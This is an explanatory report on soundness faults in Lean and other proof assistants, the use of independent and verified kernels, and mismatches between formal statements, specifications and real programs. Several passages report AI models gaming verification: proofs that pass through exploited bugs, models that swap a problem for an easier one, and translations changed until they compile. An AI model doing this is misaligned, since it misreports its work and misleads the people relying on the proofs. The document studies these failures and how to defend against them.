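At about the same time, Lean's developers fixed a unification fault in the matcher of SymM, a rewriting engine that `grind` and several other tactics share. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the matcher could unify metavariables unsoundly when a pattern was nonlinear, meaning that it contained the same unknown more than once. For instance, the pattern ?x + ?x should match a + a but not a + b, because ?x can't have two values.

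A mistake like this in Isabelle's kernel could create a false theorem. Lean's release notes list its correction with ordinary tactic fixes, separately from the kernel's soundness fixes.

### Isabelle and the size of the kernel

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an AI-found fault in Isabelle's kernel. Isabelle may have fewer faults, or fewer people may have used models to look for them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in the number of faults found in Lean's kernel and checkers, and mentions that other, unnamed proof assistants had one too.

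Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) responded to the Collatz case by criticising how much Lean's kernel has to do. Lean and Rocq build inductive types into their logics, and Rocq also builds in recursive functions and pattern matching, so the code for them must be correct. Isabelle/HOL derives all of these from a few basic axioms. To define a type of trees, it first turns the definition into an operation on sets, then proves that there is a smallest set closed under that operation, and takes the trees from that set. If the code for this has a bug, the kernel rejects one of the steps and the definition fails.

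This argument is strong for the Collatz fault, which couldn't have produced a false theorem in a system that derives its nested types. It doesn't cover the unifier, where a mistake would matter in Isabelle because the unifier is part of its kernel. Lean's kernel has no unifier, so the OpenAI search provides no evidence about Isabelle's. Paulson acknowledges that people have found only a few soundness faults in Isabelle, but that someone could find a serious one at any time. For readers whose main concern is soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two other proof assistants in the LCF tradition, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

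### Whether a second kernel helps

De Moura's postmortem argues that checking with independent kernels still works. Kumar's proof needed two different faults in two separately written programs, and one of those faults was already fixed. Nanoda also caught all of the further mistakes that Selsam found in July. Its record on the main faults is mixed:

| Fixed in Lean | What went wrong in the official kernel | nanoda |
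|---|---|---|
| 4.32.2 | It skipped terms in nested types | Didn't share the fault, but an older version accepted Kumar's proof |
| 4.33.0 | It failed to recognise some levels as Prop | Caught it |
| 4.33.1 | Its answers about equality depended on earlier ones | Caught both exploits |
| 4.33.1 | It allowed data to be extracted from some proofs | Accepted the false proof |
| 4.33.1 | A memory counter could overflow | Not affected |

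Paulson is much less impressed with independent checkers, and knew of no case in which one had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either when the first breaks down. One counterexample is the fault that nanoda exposed in the arithmetic of Lean's kernel in 2022. The faults from July and August 2026 are weaker counterexamples, because Selsam's models found them and nanoda rejected the false proofs afterwards. This shows that nanoda would have protected its users, but not that running it on everyday proofs would have revealed the faults.

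How much protection a second kernel adds depends on where the bad proof comes from. If an accidental error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping past each of two kernels, and the two chances are independent, it has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of slipping past both. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who is looking for faults, because the attacker needs only one usable fault in each kernel and a proof that exploits both.

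Faults in two kernels don't always let a false proof past both, because each kernel has to accept the whole file, including the part that exploits the other's fault. The fault in nested types made this unusually easy. Lean's kernel didn't check a certain term at all, so an attacker could choose that term to exploit any weakness in another checker. The Lean project warned of this when it released the fix, and advised people who may receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

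Sometimes two kernels have the same fault. Nanoda shared the fault in how Lean's kernel extracts data from proofs, although Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean didn't. Lean4Lean shared the fault in nested types because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's.

The Lean Kernel Arena had 7 checkers and 133 tests in March 2026 and, according to Breitner, 36 checkers by December. After the Collatz case, Lean's developers added tests for that fault and a related one, so a new checker that repeats either mistake will fail publicly. Comparator's live service also began running nanoda by default. By December, the service was reporting the results of six kernel checks for each proof, according to *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026).

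### Whether models exploit faults unprompted

In all of these cases, someone was looking for faults or publicised one. A separate concern is that a model might find a fault while trying to prove a theorem and use it because that is easier than finding a valid proof. Breitner calls this concern theoretical. He has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, only publicity stunts made to look that way.

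However, a model can benefit from a bug without planning to exploit it. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug involving `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), at least three proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers had counted as successes depended on this bug, one for a miniF2F problem and two for PutnamBench problems. The bug was in Lean's frontend, not its kernel, but training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its output will reward a proof that relies on such a bug as much as a valid one.

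The same reasoning led Max, one of two bettors in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager*, to bet that models will exploit soundness faults in Lean. Max argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Max adds that this may already have happened, because it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its reported faults deliberately. But the Lean Language Reference attributes the discovery of the three faults from August to adversarial testing.

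### Checkers with a proof of correctness

Testing and extra kernels make an undetected fault less likely, but only a proof can rule one out. In late July, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it justified each of its steps in set theory. For example, whenever the checker found two terms equal, it would also have to prove that they stood for the same set. This would have certified each accepted proof without anyone having to verify the whole checker.

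The modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow. Constructing the set-theoretic statements took a lot of extra work, as did some of the steps. For example, before replacing (λx. b) a with its result, the checker had to confirm again that a was a suitable input, because the facts it had already proved about the whole expression didn't guarantee this.

The abandoned project produced a useful tool, lean-inductive-models. It rebuilds Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves their computation rules as ordinary theorems. This is close to what Paulson recommends, but the tool is a separate program, and Lean's kernel keeps its built-in rules. The tool catches both exploits that used the equality cache.

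Breitner's next checker, con-leche, avoids the overhead of justifying each step because a single proof covers every run. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under his supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, according to the proof, any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A collection containing a proof of False can't have such a model, so con-leche can't accept one if the set theory is consistent. It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

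Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the verification has the same circularity as Nipkow and Roßkopf's work on Isabelle. Because a fault in the compiler or runtime could also undermine con-leche, Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust. The translation, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm.

Lean has included nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron since version 4.35.0, released in October 2026. One command exports a project and runs all four on it, along with the official kernel. When the Riemann hypothesis proof came out in November, the people checking it used con-leche.

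These checks help only if someone runs them. Three papers without Lean code in OpenAI's October release have since been retracted because of a sign error. According to Xena, as of mid-November nobody had systematically run its recommended tests for AI-generated Lean on the papers that did have Lean code.

The size of projects also makes external checking harder. De Moura reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, about five times as many as Mathlib, and that another project has more than 50 million. He expects even larger projects and writes that the current method, which exports a whole project for an external kernel, does not scale to them. Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on external checkers that recheck only what has changed.

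## What a checked proof leaves open about statements and code

Extra kernels and verified checkers test a proof against a formal statement, but they can't test whether the statement is the one its author meant, which was the last of the four premises behind Lean's design. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give an example. Suppose someone wants to prove that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but the theorem in the file is that every prime equal to 4 is odd. Lean accepts it because no prime equals 4, so the claim has no counterexample.

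Anyone who reads that statement can see what is wrong with it, but mistakes are much harder to see in the parts of a statement that Lean infers.

### Parts of a statement that Lean infers

The elaborator fills gaps in statements the same way it fills gaps in proofs, and an unintended value in a statement changes the theorem.

Suppose someone asks for a proof that the square root of a real number x is at most x whenever x is at least 1. A model might write the square root as x to the power 1/2:

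```
theorem root_le (x : ℝ) (h : 1 ≤ x) : x ^ (1 / 2) ≤ x := by
  simpa using h
```

Lean accepts this, but the theorem isn't about square roots. The types of the base and the exponent are implicit inputs of the power operation. Unification determines the base's type because x is real, but it can't determine the exponent's type, because 1 and 2 can belong to any number type. Lean therefore uses a default from Mathlib and makes the exponent a natural number. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0, x to the power 0 is 1, and the theorem is that if 1 ≤ x, then 1 ≤ x.

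The kernel receives a term that gives the exponent's type as ℕ but doesn't record whether the author specified that type or Lean filled it in. A real number can be raised to a natural power, all the types agree, and the statement is true, so the kernel accepts the proof.

The author can fix the statement by writing the exponent as `(1 : ℝ) / 2`. The slip can also turn a true claim into a false one. With a natural exponent, `x ^ (1 / 2) * x ^ (1 / 2) = x` means 1 = x, so even a model that is good at mathematics would fail to prove it for all nonnegative x.

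Lean also inserts coercions, which convert a value from one type to another, and their position can change the result. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 5 is 0. The result is −3 if Lean converts 2 and 5 to real numbers before subtracting, but 0 if it converts after subtracting. If an author names a − b early in a file, while a and b are natural numbers, the subtraction stops at 0 everywhere that name appears. The instructions in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) for comparing a formal statement with the original problem give subtraction cut off at 0 as an example of an inconsistency.

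Type-class instances can also change a statement's meaning. An instance defines a type class's operations, such as measuring distance, for a particular type, and Lean finds it automatically by unification. For pairs of real numbers, Mathlib's instance defines the distance between two points as the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences, so the points at distance 1 from the origin form a square. A theorem about "the unit circle" that uses ordinary pairs is about this square, and stating it about a circle requires a different type, `EuclideanSpace`.

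Some surprises come from Mathlib's definitions rather than from inference. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets x / 0 and log 0 to 0. A statement that omits the condition excluding zero may still be provable, but its result for zero is an artefact of the library.

### How often AI-written statements are wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often statements that Lean accepts have the wrong meaning. They took 227 statements from four open university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra, and had eight AI systems translate them into Lean without proofs. A translation passed if Lean accepted it and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

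The best system tested was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search for lemmas and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations, but only 57.7% also passed the judges. Three people reviewed the 67 translations that Lean accepted and the judges rejected, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong. So for at least 24% of the textbook statements, the agent wrote valid Lean that meant something different from the original.

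Lean's error messages contributed to this. Giving the agent access to them accounted for most of the increase in how often its output compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the faithfulness test. A model can remove an error by correcting the translation or by changing what the theorem claims.

Newer models did much better. With no tools and a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced translations that the GPT-5.2 judge accepted for 83% of the statements, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 itself. A further review attributed only 4 of their 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly grading its own work, although Zhang and colleagues had first checked the review method against human labels. The review didn't cover accepted translations, which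 can also be wrong. An expert who checked 70 of the older agent's accepted translations found 3 unfaithful.

Automated judges can also approve far too many translations. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined translations of miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems. An automated judge approved about 97% of the translations by the model Herald, while people approved 60–70%. The benchmark's own Lean statements had been in use for years, yet 16 were unprovable as written because of errors such as missing brackets or the wrong library function.

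Translating a whole research paper is harder, because the meaning of a theorem depends on definitions elsewhere in the paper. *Paper2Lean* (2026) tested a system for this on 20 papers. Four experts in mathematical optimisation compared the translations with the originals, with two checking each paper. They found no discrepancies in 13 papers and 21 unfaithful statements across the other seven. All 21 were in developments that Lean had accepted with no `sorry`.

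Long-running projects by people contain such errors too. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched the histories of 18 Lean projects for statements that might not match their sources. They collected 197 cases, and in 110 of them the statement didn't match. Because they were looking for likely mistakes, that proportion doesn't estimate how common such errors are, but the cases show that the errors can be hard to notice.

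One theorem concerned a series of random amounts, which can be thought of as the winnings from successive rounds of a fair game. A game is fair if each round's expected winnings, given everything known beforehand, are zero. Because of an indexing mistake, the Lean version also required each round's winnings to be known before the round began. The expected value of a known amount is the amount itself, so the theorem was true but covered only games in which all winnings were zero. The developers later repaired it in a change whose title began "Fix vacuity".

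### Fixing, reading and testing the statement

The most direct protection is to have a person write the statement and the model supply only the proof. Comparator enforces this rule. Without this rule, a model can alter the problem. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes models that replace a question with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. The system in *Paper2Lean* could revise statements while it worked on the proofs, so its reviewers examined the final statements.

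A fixed statement also means that people need to read only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on. An intermediate lemma that doesn't mean what its name suggests does no harm, because the kernel checks that the final theorem still follows. Qiu and colleagues report that the main theorem of a Lean project on Brownian motion depends on 227 declarations, and that a tool called Lean Compass narrows these to 14 that a reviewer should examine.

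*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used a fixed specification on a much larger scale to verify libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. One agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents wrote the proofs but could not change what had to be proved. The proofs came to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which is far fewer but still a lot to read closely.

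Reading the statement as typed isn't enough. Both the source and Lean's default display show the exponent in `root_le` as `1 / 2`. The option `pp.numericTypes` makes Lean display `(1 : ℕ) / (2 : ℕ)`, which exposes the mistake, and `pp.all` displays every implicit input, coercion and instance. But full output is tiring to read, as Appel and colleagues found with their safety specification. Writing out types in the source wherever a number could belong to more than one type is often more practical.

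Tests can reveal mistakes that readers miss. If `x ^ (1 / 2)` is meant to be the square root of x, it should equal 2 when x is 4, but Lean proves that it equals 1. For a theorem with assumptions, an author can prove that some object satisfies all of them, which is impossible if they require a prime equal to 4. The object should be typical, though. A game in which all winnings are zero satisfies the assumptions of the faulty theorem about fair games, so testing with it would miss the mistake, but an ordinary series of coin tosses would reveal it.

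Language models can help with reviewing, but they aren't reliable enough to replace a person. Qiu and colleagues tested six models, and the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the cases correctly. Always answering "misaligned" would have scored 56%. The models were given the relevant definitions, which a reviewer who sees only the theorem doesn't have.

### Specifications of programs

For a program, the statement to prove is its specification. It typically has a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input.

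In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what "verified" means when a model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier. They reproduced a published method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, making ten attempts at each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had shown only properties such as termination and the absence of invalid array accesses. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

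These figures reflect the method more than the model, because the example in the prompt had no postcondition for the model to imitate. A postcondition can also be meaningful without referring to a separate definition. Still, treating the 99.1% as a measure of correctness would be badly misleading.

Requiring a specification helps only if the specification is strong enough. Vempaty and colleagues describe a program meant to return the largest number in a list, with a postcondition that the result is at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies this postcondition. In their own system, every program had to satisfy a named specification written by another AI agent. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed tests that weren't given to the system. Some failures may have come from other parts of the process, but when a program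 meets its specification and fails a correct test, the specification is usually too weak.

One way to find a weak specification is to turn its postcondition into a program and check that it accepts known correct answers and rejects known wrong ones. Here the program would accept 0 as the maximum of 5, 3 and 7, which shows that the postcondition is too weak. Preconditions need tests as well. *VERINA* (2025) describes a model-written precondition that required an input k to be less than the number of distinct elements in a list, when k could also equal that number. A valid test case that violates the precondition exposes the error. If the error went unnoticed, the proof would not cover the excluded inputs, and the program could do anything on them.

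### From a theorem to a running program

Even with the right specification, a theorem is about a mathematical description of a program, while users run machine code. Several things connect the two, and a fault in any of them can make the program misbehave despite a valid proof:

- The specification has to capture what users need.
- The model of the programming language has to describe correctly what each operation does, including in unusual cases such as overflow.
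- If the program isn't written in the proof assistant's own language, something has to translate it there without changing its behaviour.
- The compiler has to produce machine code that does what the source code describes.
- The runtime, which is the supporting code that allocates memory and reads files, has to work, as do the operating system and the processor.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a system that uses automatic tools to translate cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI provers proved some of the theorems. Lean's kernel checked every proof, but the proofs are only about the translated code. Other researchers had found that Hax, one of the translation tools, doesn't preserve the behaviour of certain Rust programs, so Klaus and colleagues used only simple functions that Hax was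 known to handle well.

The theorems in that project also show how little a specification may require. The AI prover Aleph proved two upper bounds on the result of a function that computes how much to shrink a problem in each round of a protocol. Both bounds matter for security, but a function that always returned 0 would satisfy them too.

A model can also write the Lean version itself, which is riskier because no fixed translation connects it to the source. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise part of Anthropic's software, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, since a bug is real if the original program exhibits it. But it doesn't show that the program is correct, because the proofs are about the model's description of the code.

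### Two bugs around a verified program

A test of lean-zip shows what can go wrong beyond what a proof covers. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program for compressing and extracting files, in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan describes testing a Lean-verified program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the tests wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 executions, wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against similar software, and found two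 bugs.

One fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory to leave room for bookkeeping. This sum is stored in 64 bits, so if n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but lets the program write far more, which can corrupt other data. A 156-byte ZIP file that falsely declares an enormous size can trigger this. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and any Lean program that read files in the same way.

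The other bug was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives, which no proof covered. The code tried to reserve as much memory as the file's declared size without checking that size, so a false value could crash the program. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the declared size with the actual file.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, not an attacker's file. The theorem alone also doesn't guarantee that the program makes files smaller, since it would hold if both functions returned their input unchanged.

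The agent found no memory errors in the program's Lean code. Gopinathan compares this with a 2011 test of CompCert, a C compiler, which found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. The proofs alone don't explain the lean-zip result, though, because Lean's type system prevents many memory errors in any Lean program, and the archive code, which has no theorems, had no memory errors of its own either.

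### When the proof and the program use different definitions

When Lean compiles a program, it replaces some functions with faster handwritten code. The kernel checks proofs against the original definition, so a theorem about the function applies to the running program only if the two versions agree.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a Lean function whose compiled version behaved differently from its definition in Lean's logic. The function, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, extracts part of a piece of text. When asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the function as defined in the logic returns empty text, because there is nothing at that position. The compiled version returned the entire original text.

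Trail of Bits turned this disagreement into a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Ordinary evaluation in Lean proved that the extracted text was empty, while `native_decide`, which accepts the answer of compiled code, proved that the same text was "a truly marvelous proof". These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including the theorem. The joke came shortly after Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a genuine Lean proof, which Claude wrote in 11 days.

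The kernel wasn't at fault. Lean's list of the theorem's axioms included an extra one from `native_decide`, so comparator would reject the proof unless the recipient had permitted that axiom. Lean's developers fixed the part of the fault that threatened memory safety about three hours after the report, and fixed the disagreement within five days.

For software, the same fault matters even if nobody uses `native_decide`. Someone could prove with the kernel alone that a program never reveals text past a certain position, and the compiled program could still return all of it. Listing the theorem's axioms would not reveal the problem, because the theorem would be true of the definition it is about.

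### Proofs about compiled code

Proving the theorem about the machine code itself, as in the later proof-carrying code systems, avoids relying on the translation and the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that the same method covers programs from any compiler or language. The proof has to deal with thousands of low-level instructions, but AI has made this far more practical.

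Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest project of this kind, a collaboration with the company Theorem. In a few weeks, Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 libraries, all already part of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software.

Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with small test programs that pass generated input to the library and report any crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 such test programs. Each theorem states that on every input under 64 MB, and not only the large sample a fuzzer tries, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers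 wrote into the code).

Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, which came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. In those cases the theorem is about the repaired code, so anyone still running the old version isn't protected.

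The theorems have several other limits:

- They cover the parts of a library that the test programs reach. Another program could call the same library in a way that no test does.
- They don't show that the library gives correct results. A library that ignored its input and returned nothing could pass many of the tests.
- They assume a single-threaded program, with all its libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory.
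- They depend on a formal model of Linux and of RISC-V, the processor design for which the programs were compiled.

RISC-V is simpler to model than x86, the design used in most desktop computers and servers. But the same source code compiles to different machine code on x86, which the proof doesn't cover. To transfer the guarantee, someone would have to trust that both compilers preserve the behaviour of the source, or prove the theorem again for x86. Leip reports what may be the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program on x86, including the standard C library.

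Using existing tests as specifications avoids much of the risk of a mismatched statement, because programmers had already written the tests for their own purposes. It also limits what the proofs can establish, since most fuzz tests only detect crashes. The Signal proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues establish much more, including that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. But properties like this need new specifications, and people have to check that those are right.
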